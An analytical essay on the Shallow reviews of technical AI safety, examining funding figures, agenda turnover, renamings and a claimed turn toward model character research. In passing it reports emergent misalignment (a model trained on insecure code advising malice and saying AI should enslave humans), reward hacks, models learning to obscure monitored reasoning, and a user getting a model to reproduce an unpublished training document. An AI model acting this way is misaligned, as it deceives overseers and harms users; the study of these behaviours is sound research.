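- In 2024, a one-person agenda on keeping a model's written reasoning honest has $505,000, the funding for all of the AI Futures Project.
- Also in 2024, the entry for Anthropic has $4 billion, with the note "safety fraction unknown".

Anthropic's $4 billion makes any total useless. All the other sums in the 2024 edition add up to roughly $100 million, so Anthropic would have almost 98 per cent of the recorded money. The entry gives no basis for estimating how much of the $4 billion would go to safety. If 1 per cent did, that would be $40 million, less than half of what everyone else had, while 5 per cent would be $200 million, about twice what everyone else had.

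The compilers also changed what they counted as money. In the 2023 edition, "resources" could mean income, grants, a programme's budget or computing time, such as the roughly $100 million of compute listed for OpenAI's Superalignment team. The 2024 edition counts only publicly announced funding for 2023–24. The listed funding for reward learning, which tries to infer what people want from their behaviour, fell by more than 99.9 per cent between the two editions, from $12.2 million to ">$1500". But the first figure was the whole 2021 funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the second apparently covers only whatever small grants the compilers could find.

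Small grants are the easiest to record accurately, because charitable funders often publish them and the recipient may work on only one agenda. The 2024 edition lists $60,000 for Altair's agenda and $74,000 for Simplex, a group that studies what structures a model must track to predict text. It usually lists "N/A" for work at large companies, where most of the money probably is.

Arb Research stopped collating public funding figures in 2025, but those figures were of little use for measuring trends. A few sums remain in the entries. The entry for the agenda on model values lists $289,000 from one funder for the Center for AI Safety, along with an estimate of 30 people. That is less than $10,000 per person, so most of the money must come from elsewhere. Theory and model psychology can't be fairly compared by funding.

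The old figures can still show that a particular project received a grant, or help a donor find work that depends on one funder. To turn them into a time series, somebody would have to separate each organisation's safety spending from its other spending, divide it among agendas, and cover the same twelve months for every organisation. Few organisations publish enough detail for this.

### Why count small agendas equally?

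A plain count of agendas is useful for measuring how many ideas people are trying, and for that purpose it makes sense to count a three-person programme as much as a department. The learning-theoretic agenda has about three people, at most 0.3 per cent of the 2025 staff total even when post-training is excluded from that total, so it would be invisible on a chart weighted by staff. Yet the field might lose an entire approach if those three people stopped working on it, whereas outsiders might not notice if three people left an agenda of several hundred.

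Measuring by funding would hide even more. Six of the 14 theory entries in the 2024 edition have funding figures, totalling about $3.8 million. Nearly 80 per cent of that is for two organisations, the Alignment Research Center and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Under the formula used for evaluations, the six funded entries would count as about three. The other eight would count as zero, although people were working on them.

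A map weighted by money would have left out the 2024 entry on detecting dishonesty from a model's internal workings, which had three people, all volunteers or self-funded, and listed its funding as "none". A year later, the agenda on lie and deception detectors had an estimated 10–50 people and 11 outputs, including a set of tests for lie detectors whose first author was one of the people in the 2024 entry. Part of the increase comes from merging two older headings, but the later work still shows that the agenda was worth listing before it had funding.

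The strongest objection to an unweighted count is that compilers can create agendas by splitting headings, as the evaluations group shows. The count is fair to small programmes only if compilers apply the same rule to large ones, such as separating two lines of work whenever they have different aims and could continue without each other. Under that rule, red-teaming's 57 outputs might well be split into several agendas, and some of theory's nine agendas might be combined into one.

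## How agendas vanish, change name and return

If the three people behind the learning-theoretic agenda gave it up, its heading would probably disappear from the next map. Headings also disappear when compilers rename, merge or forget them, and in the Shallow reviews this seems to happen more often than an agenda actually ending.

In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, the compilers listed agendas that had published nothing that year separately from those in the graveyard.

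| What the compilers did | Example | Had the work stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the heading | The learning-theoretic agenda, all three editions | No |
| Followed the researchers' change of name | The company Conjecture's "Cognitive Emulation", which became "Cognitive Software" in 2024 | No |
| Chose a new name themselves | "Prosaic alignment", which became "iterative alignment" in 2024 | No |
| Merged two entries | Open Agency Architecture and provably safe systems, 2024 | No |
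| Listed it as having no public output | Anthropic's externalised reasoning oversight, 2024 | Unclear |
| Put it in the graveyard | The agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2024 | The team had, but the research hadn't |
| Left it out without comment | Steve Byrnes's programme, first version of 2024 | No |

The compilers came up with the new name "iterative alignment" themselves. They thought a label should be acceptable to the people it covers, and doubted that "prosaic" was. Anyone searching the 2024 edition for the old heading could conclude that an agenda with about 1,000 people had vanished.

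A year before his comment got him back into the 2024 edition, Byrnes also commented on *Appendices to the live agendas*, which had named him beside a proposal to steer models with brain data. He said he had never done any research remotely like that, and Leech said he would probably add a section on Byrnes's actual work to the main post, which now has one. Both entries may therefore exist because Byrnes read the posts and complained. His work continued throughout, and the 2025 entry, now called "Brainlike-AGI Safety", repeats most of the 2023 description.

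### What is in the graveyards

Gavin Leech's 2023 graveyard of research agendas has 17 entries, but 11 of them point to related work that was still going on. For example, an arrow leads from iterated distillation and amplification, a plan for building a capable AI in stages from weaker ones, to two newer methods of supervising models. Leech also listed "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" in the graveyard, although his entry on reward learning, which he listed as active, quotes researchers who still wanted "provably beneficial systems".

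Two more entries have question marks, which leaves four that Leech listed as dead without qualification. At least two of those were closely related to work that was still active. One is quantilizers, which are AIs that choose at random among the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the top one. The 2023 edition has a live entry for AIs that settle for a good enough result, and the 2024 version of that entry names Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers. Another is software that suggests what the parts of a network mean. By 2024, the research group Transluce was publishing automatic descriptions of neurons.

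The 2024 graveyard is harder to count, because its entries include an institute, a team, the name of a team and 14 people under "Old-school OpenAI". At least four of those people (Jan Leike, Jacob Hilton, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo) also appear under live agendas in the same edition. David Krueger's Cambridge lab is in the graveyard too, while his lab at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, has a live entry. The number of graveyard entries is therefore a poor guide to how many lines of research ended.

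### Debate and written reasoning

In debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person judges between them. The hope is that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Leech put debate in the 2023 graveyard, noting that it "is now called Critiques and ERO" (ERO presumably stands for externalised reasoning oversight). In the same edition he described an active collaboration between Anthropic and New York University as "debate 2.0", and listed a paper on "doubly-efficient debate" among Google DeepMind's outputs.

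A third live entry quotes a plan to help humans supervise strong agents, partly by checking that an AI's explanations match its real reasoning. The only person it names is Geoffrey Irving, who had co-written the 2018 paper that proposed debate. A year later the entry listed progress on doubly-efficient debate. In 2025 Arb Research repeated the plan almost word for word under the heading "Debate" and listed six outputs. Someone comparing the 2023 graveyard with the 2025 headings would think work on debate had stopped and resumed, when only the name had disappeared and returned.

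Externalised reasoning oversight is a less clear case. In 2023 Leech described it as training models to write out their actual reasoning in a language people can read, then penalising reasoning that looks dangerous or discarding models that produce it. He named two people at Anthropic, Tamera Lanham and Ansh Radhakrishnan, and listed two outputs. The 2024 compilers found no public output. In 2025 Arb Research listed 17 outputs under "Chain of thought monitoring".

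Both agendas rely on reading a model's written reasoning, and both fail if that reasoning doesn't reflect what the model is doing. They differ over training. Arb Research warn that optimisation pressure can make the reasoning obscure, and the first paper they list has "the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation" in its title. On that view, penalising dangerous-looking reasoning could teach a model to hide it, so a supporter of monitoring might reject that half of the 2023 plan. The other half, discarding models, fits the newer agenda better.

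The 2025 entry mentions neither Lanham nor Radhakrishnan, so the newer agenda is better described as a descendant of the older one than as the same agenda renamed. Kokotajlo's 2024 one-person agenda is a plausible link between the two, since its aim was to leave the written reasoning unoptimised so that people could use it for control.

The apparent sequence of two outputs, then none, then 17 also compares one company's project with a heading that covers the whole field. Some of the growth is probably real, though, because in September 2024 companies began releasing models that reason at length, which gave researchers much more text to monitor.

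### When a team ends

MIRI's agent foundations team worked on the mathematics of goals and rational agents. By the 2024 edition, MIRI had turned to policy. The compilers put the team in the graveyard but noted that some members were still working on alignment elsewhere. A year later Arb Research listed ten outputs under "Agent foundations" and named former MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, among others.

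But the former team doesn't account for most of the list. At least four of the ten outputs are by Cole Wyeth, alone or with others, and two are by Alex Altair, who had his own agenda in 2024. Former members contributed more under neighbouring headings, including Demski's work on whether an AI can trust a modified version of itself. Closing the team removed an employer and probably some of the work, but the research didn't depend on one organisation. The learning-theoretic agenda also survived, although the 2024 edition no longer lists MIRI among its funders, as the 2023 edition did.

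OpenAI's Superalignment team is a more disputed case. The team planned to prepare to align an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then have that AI help with the rest. In 2023 Leech estimated that it had about 30 staff. The 2024 review listed only "the name" of the team in its graveyard and kept automated alignment research as an active agenda.

A reader asked in the comments whether the team had ended, not just its name. One of the compilers replied that the members seemed to have changed, but that they overlapped with the people continuing the agenda. The reader had the impression from press coverage that the team had dissolved completely and that its leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had left. Leike had also said that OpenAI wasn't providing the computing time it had promised. The reader hadn't seen any new work from OpenAI on an automated alignment researcher.

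The compiler and the reader disagreed at first because "Superalignment" could mean the team, OpenAI's own plan or the general idea of automating alignment research. The compiler thought OpenAI's Alignment Science group was continuing something relevant, but said the main point was that work on the agenda continued elsewhere even though the team had gone. The reader accepted this.

The general idea continued after the team ended. In 2025 Arb Research listed a Google DeepMind team for automated alignment research and a paper on automating AI safety by Jacques Thibodeau, who was also in the 2024 entry, and two colleagues. It is less certain whether OpenAI's own plan survived. Arb Research found "no named successor to Superalignment" there, but a company can continue a project without naming a team after it. If nobody replaced the promised computing time, calling the agenda "alive" also hides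 a large loss.

### Which copy of the post?

The compilers keep editing their posts after publication. In 2023 a reader was surprised not to find "Iterated Amplification" on the list. It was listed as "IDA", and Leech then spelled out the abbreviation in the main post. In July 2026 *Appendices to the live agendas*, which contains the same graveyard, still had only "IDA", so a search for the full name finds the agenda in only one of the two posts.

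Edits can also create false exits and arrivals. Byrnes seems to have been added to both the 2023 and 2024 editions through the comments. He would look like he had left if the corrected 2023 post were compared with the first version of the 2024 post, and like a newcomer if the first version of the 2023 post were compared with the corrected 2024 post.

Leech's 2023 entry on "safety scaffolds", which surround an untrusted model with monitors and filters, also seems to have been added after a reader suggested it. It is next to a closely related entry on control, and only the control entry continues into 2024. Anyone comparing the corrected 2023 post with the 2024 one would therefore see an agenda disappear that the original 2023 post may never have included.

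Anyone measuring turnover should give the date of each copy and allow each edition a similar amount of time for corrections. Six months would probably be enough for most editions.

### Calculating turnover

Counting how many old headings are missing from a new edition would treat every change of name as an ending. A better method follows a fixed panel of agendas:

1. Choose the panel from a dated copy of the first edition, using a rule that doesn't depend on what happened later.
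2. Write down each agenda's names, people, aim and distinctive methods.
3. Look for all of these in the later edition, including under other headings and in the lists of papers.
4. Count an agenda as continued if its aim survives along with some of its people or methods. Count it as ended only if there is evidence that the work stopped. Report agendas that can't be found, or whose continuation is doubtful, separately.

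If the panel has N agendas, of which E ended, A are absent and D are doubtful, the lowest defensible exit rate is E ÷ N and the highest is (E + A + D) ÷ N.

The panel below contains all 12 agendas listed under two subheadings of the 2023 theory section, "Galaxy-brained end-to-end solutions" and "Understanding agency". It uses the 2023 post as of 19 May 2024, the 2024 post as of 31 May 2026 and the 2025 post as of 1 July 2026.

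| Agenda in 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | own entry | own entry | continued |
| Open Agency Architecture | part of guaranteed safe AI | part of guaranteed safe AI | continued |
| Provably safe systems | part of guaranteed safe AI | part of guaranteed safe AI | continued |
| Causal models of agents | own entry | papers under three other headings | continued |
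| Hierarchical agency (how small agents combine into larger ones) | own entry | part of "Aligning what?" | continued |
| Shard theory (goals as collections of learned influences) | entry for its "descendents" | one method, under unlearning | doubtful |
| Boundaries between agents and their surroundings | own entry, half a person | an essay by its main researcher | doubtful |
| Cognitive emulation | renamed entry | not found | absent |
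| QACI (an AI that works out its own formal goal) | own entry | not found | absent |
| Formal definitions of disempowerment | no full entry | not found | absent |
| Predictions that influence their own outcomes | no full entry | not found | absent |
| "Sharp left turn" group (how an AI's goals might change as it grows more capable) | no full entry | not found | probably ended |

The exit rate over the two years ranges from 1 in 12 (8 per cent) to 7 in 12 (58 per cent). Comparing headings alone would have given 11 in 12 (92 per cent), because only the learning-theoretic agenda still has its own heading under the old name.

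The one probable ending, that of the sharp left turn group, is debatable. In 2023 the group's only listed output was a postmortem and its three named members were marked "in the past", but one of them, Hebbar, had a grant of $269,200. If the work was already over when Leech listed it, it doesn't belong in the panel, and the range becomes 0 to 55 per cent. Another former member, Thomas Kwa, is the lead author of a 2025 paper on how long a task AI can complete, so tracking people without checking their aims would have made the group seem to have survived.

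The heading for causal work has disappeared, but Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and Francis Rhys Ward, all named in its 2023 entry, have papers listed under capability evaluations, control and multi-agent theory. Google DeepMind also still has a Causal Incentives Working Group.

Some of the absent projects may have finished. The entries on disempowerment and on self-influencing predictions had one or two people each and grants of no more than $60,300, and the money would not have lasted long. Six of the nine agendas that appeared in 2024 lost their headings in 2025, when Arb Research reorganised the taxonomy around types of solution, so the timing of those losses is weak evidence of when any work stopped. But the 2025 search was much wider, so absence from that edition is somewhat stronger evidence that work had ended than absence from the 2024 edition.

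Most of the gap between 8 and 58 per cent comes from six agendas, and emailing the people who ran them could probably narrow it considerably. If Arb Research published, with permission, the answers it received when checking on seemingly silent agendas, readers could tell finished projects from those that had run out of money or had nothing new to show that year.

### Had the agendas "changed completely"?

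Leech wrote in 2023 that "the live agendas have changed completely" in the five years since he joined the field. He adds in a footnote that this isn't true at the level of vague subjects such as "ontology identification".

His own list suggests the claim fails well before that point. Vanessa Kosoy published the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018, and Leech listed it as live five years later. Debate also dates from 2018, and researchers were still developing it in 2023. If new mathematics and experiments were enough to count an agenda as replaced, almost any agenda would qualify, because most techniques in an active field change in five years. The claim is more plausible for names and for the most prominent projects than for the ideas behind them.

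The panel gives a rough estimate of turnover over five years. If the two-year exit rates stayed constant, the share of agendas left after five years would be the share left after two years raised to the power of 2.5. At the highest exit rate, that is (5 ÷ 12)^2.5, or about 11 per cent, which would leave one of the 12 agendas. At the lowest, it is (11 ÷ 12)^2.5, or about 80 per cent, which would leave nine or ten.

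Leech also predicts in the footnote that "a couple" of the 2023 agendas will still be around in 2028. That looks too low, because the 2023 edition has dozens of entries and even the highest rate of loss would leave several. It could still be right if the 12 theory agendas last much longer than the rest or if the losses speed up.

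## Does the record show a turn towards model character and personas?

Arb Research gave model psychology its own top-level group in the 2025 Shallow review. The 2023 and 2024 editions have no such group, so its listed outputs seem to jump from nothing to 64 in a year. Someone who reads the three reviews in order could easily conclude that researchers have turned to studying the characters of language models.

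| Agenda in 2025 | What researchers study | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Model values | what a model prefers and how it ranks outcomes | 14 |
| Character training and persona steering | the personality a model shows and ways to shape it | 13 |
| Emergent misalignment | how training a model in one bad habit produces others | 17 |
| Model specs and constitutions | written values and rules for models to follow | 11 |
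| Model psychopathology | odd behaviour that might help explain how models work | 9 |

People who claim such a turn usually mean the period from roughly 2022 to 2026, but the maps cover the start and end of that period badly. Larsen and Lifland's 2022 overview mostly has one row per organisation, so it would have had no row for character however much work on it existed. There is no 2026 edition yet. The maps are therefore mainly useful for checking whether anything changed between 2024 and 2025.

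### How much of the group is about personas?

Work on personas treats a language model as having one or more characters that people can describe and shape. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, is an influential source of the idea, and Arb Research links to it from the character agenda. A model trained on vast amounts of human text learns to continue text in almost any voice. On this view, the model is a simulator, and the helpful assistant that users talk to is one of the characters it can play.

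Much of the group has little to do with character or personas. The first paper under "Model values" is about what a chatbot infers about its user. Another has language models play repeated games against each other, and a paper under "Model psychopathology" reports that some models can't describe images from memory. Judging mainly by titles, about 14 of the group's 61 separate works are clearly framed around personas. Other groups also contain some related work, such as the agenda on whether stories about AI in the training data affect how models see themselves.

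Only seven of the 61 have "persona" or "character" in the title, and one of them is about whether temporary personas bias a model's reasoning. Still, none of the output titles in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* contains either word. If researchers had written as many such papers in 2024, and the 2025 search was 2.2 times as thorough, as the growth in links suggests, the 2024 compilers should have found 7 ÷ 2.2, or about 3.2. If they found each paper independently of the others, the chance of finding none is e^(−3.2), or about 4 per cent.

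That suggests some real growth but doesn't prove it. If the 2025 search was five times as thorough for this subject, the expected number falls to 1.4 and the chance of finding none rises to about 25 per cent. The 2024 compilers also shortened some titles to an author and a year, such as "Yang 2024", which could have removed a relevant word.

### Where the work was before

The name "model psychology" predates the group. In 2023 Gavin Leech wrote "See also Model Psychology" in the entry on capability evaluations, and explained that model psychology is to interpretability as psychology is to neuroscience. Most of the group's agendas also have predecessors.

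| Agenda in 2025 | Closest work in 2023 | Closest work in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model psychopathology | "Eliciting model anomalies", no outputs | the same heading, nine outputs |
| Model specs and constitutions | post-training; a collaboration on debate | post-training; OpenAI's Alignment Science |
| Model values | capability evaluations; a line in an appendix | capability evaluations; activation engineering |
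| Character training and persona steering | cyborgism | AE Studio; activation engineering |
| Emergent misalignment | goal misgeneralisation, more distantly | model anomalies, more distantly |

Model psychopathology is the clearest case of a new label for an old subject. Even the examples are the same in all three editions: glitch tokens (strings that make a model malfunction) and the reversal curse (the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to learn that B is A). The subject had nine outputs in both 2024 and 2025 while the whole list grew, so its share of the map fell from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent in the same year that it joined a group that seemed to be growing fast.

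Constitutional methods, in which developers write down principles and use them to train a model, were already part of post-training in 2023. Leech listed a paper on collective constitutional AI under post-training that year, and put *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* under the Anthropic and New York University work on debate. A year later, the compilers listed OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* under post-training and called it "Constitutional AI, redux". That paper is now the first output under "Model specs and constitutions".

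The work on model values can be traced to the Center for AI Safety. An appendix to the 2023 edition briefly mentions the center's "machine ethics" work, which was meant to teach models about intrinsic goods as well as task preferences, and describes its status at the time as unknown. The 2025 edition lists Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, both named under the center in 2024, among the people under model values.

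Work on character is the most scattered. Leech's 2023 entry on cyborgism, the use of language models to extend the abilities of human alignment researchers, names Janus and lists an output called "role play". This is presumably *Role play with large language models*, by Murray Shanahan and two co-authors, which describes a chatbot as playing a part. AE Studio's self-other overlap project, which trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, was under Miscellaneous in 2024. One paper from it is now under character training, and another is still in the company's own entry.

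*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, could also have gone somewhere else. The researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then prompt it to avoid the trait. They average the model's internal activations in each case and subtract:

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

Adding the vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Under activation engineering, the 2024 edition lists a paper on steering Llama 2 with vectors made in much the same way. A compiler who sorted by method would have listed the two papers together, leaving one fewer paper in the character agenda.

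Every edition also includes the persona idea as something most post-training work ignored. Each lists "assume no simulated agents" among the assumptions behind that work, and "simulated agents" presumably refers to characters of the kind Janus described.

### Emergent misalignment

One agenda has no real predecessor. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans, though it hadn't been trained to do either. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone didn't explain it. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly sabotage its users.

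The paper gave the phenomenon its name, and Arb Research call the resulting work a "new agenda which quickly led to a stream of exciting work". They estimate that 10 to 50 people work on it, with more than $1 million in funding. Some of the 17 outputs look for other kinds of training that cause the effect, including training on harmless-looking reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task) and on unusual aesthetic preferences. Others reproduce the effect in smaller models, look for its internal causes or try to reverse it.

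The link to personas comes mainly from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues compared the internal features of a model before and after harmful training. They found several that resembled characters, including a "toxic persona" whose strength predicted the bad behaviour. Training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. Arb Research also list a critique that attributes emergent misalignment to sensitivity to prompts. If the critique is right, there is less reason to explain emergent misalignment by a change of character.

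Emergent misalignment is easier to track than most agendas because it has a clear first paper and a distinctive name, which appears in 11 of the 17 titles. However, because the name is popular, papers on related topics use it too. *Moloch's Bargain*, about models that become less honest when they compete for an audience, has "emergent misalignment" in its title but is also listed under multi-agent theory.

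Arb Research also chose to put emergent misalignment under model psychology. They label the agenda as addressing goals that generalise badly to new situations. In 2023 that problem had its own entry under "Goal robustness", a group that still exists. If they had put the agenda there, model psychology would have 47 listed outputs instead of 64, and its largest agenda would be model values.

### Dividing up the rise

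Nearly all of the 61 works were published during the review period, but a turn also requires that researchers produced more of this kind of work than they had the year before. The table below divides the works by what best explains their presence in the 2025 group. It counts each of the three repeated works once, under the agenda that seems to fit best.

| Agenda | Works | Relabelling | Wider search | New work | Unresolved |
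|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model values | 14 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Character and personas | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Emergent misalignment | 16 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| Specs and constitutions | 11 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Model psychopathology | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 61 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 30 |

The relabelling column counts comparable works that the 2024 compilers had listed under other headings. For specifications there are two, *Deliberative Alignment* and *Rule-Based Rewards*. A search 2.2 times as thorough would have found about four, so wider search accounts for two more of the 11 works and leaves seven unexplained. For psychopathology, only five of the nine outputs from 2024 count, because the other four are about subjects such as unlearning and jailbreaks. Five times 2.2 is 11, more than the eight works in the 2025 list, so relabelling and wider search account for all eight.

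The new work column includes only the 11 works with "emergent misalignment" in the title, because the subject didn't exist under that name when the 2024 edition came out. All other works are unresolved, including *Persona Vectors*. That paper is new, but the lists can't show whether the 2024 compilers missed similar ones.

New work therefore accounts for between 11 and 41 of the 61 works, or 18 to 67 per cent. The upper limit would be 44 if the search became only 1.6 times as thorough, and 35 if it became 2.8 times as thorough. Some of the unresolved works must also come from ordinary growth rather than a turn towards the subject. That would be about four works if the subject grew by 20 per cent, like the field as a whole.

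At least two papers under "Model values" suggest that the wider search affected that category more than the table shows. The paper on repeated games first appeared as a preprint in May 2023, and *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* appeared in October 2024. Both would have been available to the 2024 compilers, but neither is named in the earlier editions. They are probably in the 2025 list because journals or conferences published them later and the team searched more widely.

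The range is lower for strictly persona-framed work. Of the 11 works that are definitely new, only OpenAI's has "persona" in its title. The other ten are about how training generalises, and someone could accept all their results without believing that models have characters. Persona-framed work therefore rose by between one and about 14 works, in an edition whose output counts add up to 826. Even 41 new works would be about 5 per cent of that total. "Turn" is a strong word for a change of that size, although a small body of work can still affect how the largest companies train their models.

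### Leech's change of mind

Leech's editorial for the 2025 edition became a separate essay, *AI in 2025* (2025). In it, he writes twice that he used to think character training was "a separate and lesser matter" than alignment training, and adds, "Now I am not sure."

Leech's reason is emergent misalignment. Researchers already knew that harmless training data could accidentally undo a model's safety training, but the new results went much further. Leech thinks they are good news overall, because a model that associates bad behaviours with each other can presumably learn to associate good ones too. A possible example he gives is that training a model to be honest about silly errors also made it more honest about hidden objectives. He also mentions Jan Kulveit's informal theory that a model's character is deeper, and therefore more robust, than the behaviour that ordinary post-training produces.

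A change of mind like this could create a category without any change in the research. A compiler who thinks character is a minor part of post-training has no reason to give it a heading or look for papers on it. Once the compiler thinks it may be central, papers that were previously one line in a long list are grouped under an agenda with a theory of change, and someone spends two hours on them. The compiler also finds more of these papers by searching for them.

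The essay points to a likely example of this in the next edition. Leech says there are strategic reasons to look after models' welfare, keep their weights after retirement or offer them a way out of conflicts with people, and that these measures may make models safer in practice. He concludes that his taxonomy might have to include "cut a deal with them" next year. Some of this work already exists, and Arb Research list a model welfare team at Anthropic. If the heading appears, readers might think the field is new, when the change was mainly in what Leech counts as technical safety.

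On the other hand, the research seems to have changed Leech's mind, not the reverse. The first paper on emergent misalignment came out about ten months before the essay. Readers want a compiler to reorganise the map after reading new results, and Leech's new view is some evidence that these results were important, though weaker evidence of how many people were working on them. Leech also wasn't the only compiler, and Arb Research describe the model psychology section as "a bottom-up set of things people happen to be doing".

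The compilers didn't claim that the field had turned towards personas. The "large trend" that Leech mentions in *AI in 2025* is his reason for adding the top-level multi-agent group. He calls the agendas on model specifications and personas "new", but work on specifications predates its new heading.

Testing a crosswalk between the reviews' categories on 2024 papers would help show whether the research changed or only how it was classified. If many of those papers belonged under character training, the category was added after the work was already under way. If a thorough search found few, Leech probably noticed a real change soon after it began.

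### What the companies were publishing

The companies' own publications are more direct evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's taxonomy. They suggest that the maps were late.

| Date | Publication |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude |
| May 2024 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Model Spec |
| June 2024 | Anthropic describes its character training in *Claude's Character* |
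| 2025 | OpenAI publishes its paper on persona features |
| 2025 | Anthropic researchers help to produce *Persona Vectors* |
| January 2026 | Anthropic publishes a new, much longer constitution |

In *Claude's Character*, Anthropic said that Claude 3, released in March 2024, was its first model to have character training as part of its alignment training. To encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, the company had the model write answers in keeping with a list of traits, rank them by how well they fitted, and learn from the rankings. This was public six months before the 2024 edition, which has no entry for it, so the lack of a heading that year doesn't mean that no one was working on character training.

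The "soul document", a long description of the character and values Anthropic wanted Claude to have, shows how much of the record can depend on luck. Leech says the company used it in more than one stage of training. Anthropic hadn't published it when Richard Weiss, who doesn't work there, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of the text. The model had come out in late November 2025, days before the end of the review period. Arb Research list Weiss's post under both Anthropic and character training. Without his post, the map would have had no record of one of that year's most important pieces of character work until Anthropic published its new constitution in January.

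Research continued in January 2026, when Christina Lu and colleagues, including Anthropic researchers, published *The Assistant Axis*. They recorded the internal activations of three openly available models playing hundreds of characters, and found that the main difference between the characters was how closely each resembled the usual assistant. Long conversations about emotional subjects could push a model away from that assistant, and limiting the drift reduced harmful answers. This work is persona-framed in the strictest sense, whether or not the next map gives it a heading.

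These publications show continuing work on character from 2023 to 2026, and more research on its internal mechanisms from 2025. But they come from only two companies, and mostly from one. In Arb Research's list of safety teams at five large AI companies in 2025, Anthropic has teams for character, "model psychiatry" and model welfare, but no team at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta has a similar name. OpenAI's paper on persona features had "a distinct author list", so it may not have come from one of the company's standing safety teams. The evidence for a turn is therefore fairly strong at Anthropic but much weaker across the field.

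## How the maps compare with other measures of the field

The companies' own publications can show whether they kept working on character, but not how fast the whole field is growing or how researchers divide their effort. Evidence on those two questions comes from counts of staff, papers and grants, and from at least one survey. Two claims from the Shallow reviews are worth checking against this evidence. The first is that the field grows by about 20 per cent a year. The second, made in 2023 and repeated in 2024, is that the field was turning from alignment (giving a model the goals its makers intend) to control (limiting the harm a model could do if alignment fails).

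### Counting staff

Stephen McAleese, who later helped compile the 2024 edition, made the best-known headcount in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). He listed organisations and estimated the number of technical researchers at each from staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and conversations with employees. He added 80 people from the Alignment Forum who worked at none of these organisations, and estimated a total of 277, with a range of 99 to 558. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), he counted 604 full-time equivalents at 67 active organisations and calculated a growth rate of 21 per cent a year.

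McAleese's 21 per cent a year is close to Arb Research's 20 per cent, but he got it by fitting a curve to the years 2010 to 2025, so it is a long-run average and a poor guide to growth in the latest year. He also had to assume the staff figures for most of those years. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from zero since its founding, which gave 28 per cent a year. For the 2025 version, he gave each organisation its present size throughout its history, as a comment under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* explains. A group with ten staff today counts as ten in its first year, which raises the early totals and flattens the curve. Because the assumption changed, the fall from 28 to 21 per cent is not evidence that growth slowed.

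Missing closures have the opposite effect, making growth look faster than it was. The 2025 list includes only three closed organisations, all of which shut in 2024. It omits any that closed earlier, which lowers the early totals.

Comparing the two lists directly avoids relying on the curve. Of the 604 FTEs in 2025, 223 were at organisations that McAleese had also named in 2022, and 238 were at organisations founded since. According to the 2025 list, the other 143 were at groups that already existed by 2022, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety, but the 2022 technical list didn't include these groups under their own names. Some of these people may have been among the 80 from the Alignment Forum, and some of the groups may have been tiny at the time. The growth rate therefore depends on how one counts these 143 FTEs.

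| How the lists are matched | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | 277 | 604 | 30% |
| Leave out the 80 from the Alignment Forum, who have no equivalent row in 2025 | 197 | 604 | 45% |
| Leave them out, but add the missing groups at their 2025 size | 340 | 604 | 21% |
| Keep them in and add the missing groups | 420 | 604 | 13% |
| Only organisations named in 2022 | 197 | 223 | 4% |

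The first four rows are all defensible estimates of the field's growth rate, and both 20 and 30 per cent are well inside their range. The last row, which isn't an estimate for the whole field, shows that the organisations McAleese already knew about barely grew as a group. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from other organisations and depends on how well he found them in both 2022 and 2025.

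McAleese may still have missed many people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) commented that he had counted only staff at AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who do the same work under another name, and that Chinese groups were notably absent. The commenter put CHAI at about 18 technical FTEs, where McAleese had 10. McAleese had given it 25 in 2022, so CHAI shrank by 60 per cent on his figure or 28 per cent on the commenter's. McAleese accepted the general point. In an earlier forum thread about the old figure of 400 people, he had said he suspected that academic safety work was growing faster than the new organisations, which would make the 21 per cent growth figure too low.

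His company figures look low too. His figure for OpenAI falls from 20 researchers in 2022 to 15 in 2025, but Arb Research name 17 people under OpenAI in a list headed "Some names". Not all of them work on safety full-time, but the list may also be incomplete.

The growth rate also depends on what counts as part of the field. McAleese estimated that non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, grew from about 100 FTEs to 500 over the same three years. With technical and non-technical work combined, the field grew from 400 to 1,100 FTEs, or 40 per cent a year. The figure of 500 is probably too high, since a researcher at one of the listed centres thought that perhaps only a quarter of its 25 FTEs should have been counted. Even so, the 20 per cent rate from the Shallow reviews shouldn't be quoted for AI safety as a whole, because they exclude policy.

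### One estimate or two?

Arb Research published its figure of 20 per cent about three months after McAleese published his figure of 21 per cent. Arb may have rounded McAleese's figure, in which case the agreement between them is not evidence that either is accurate.

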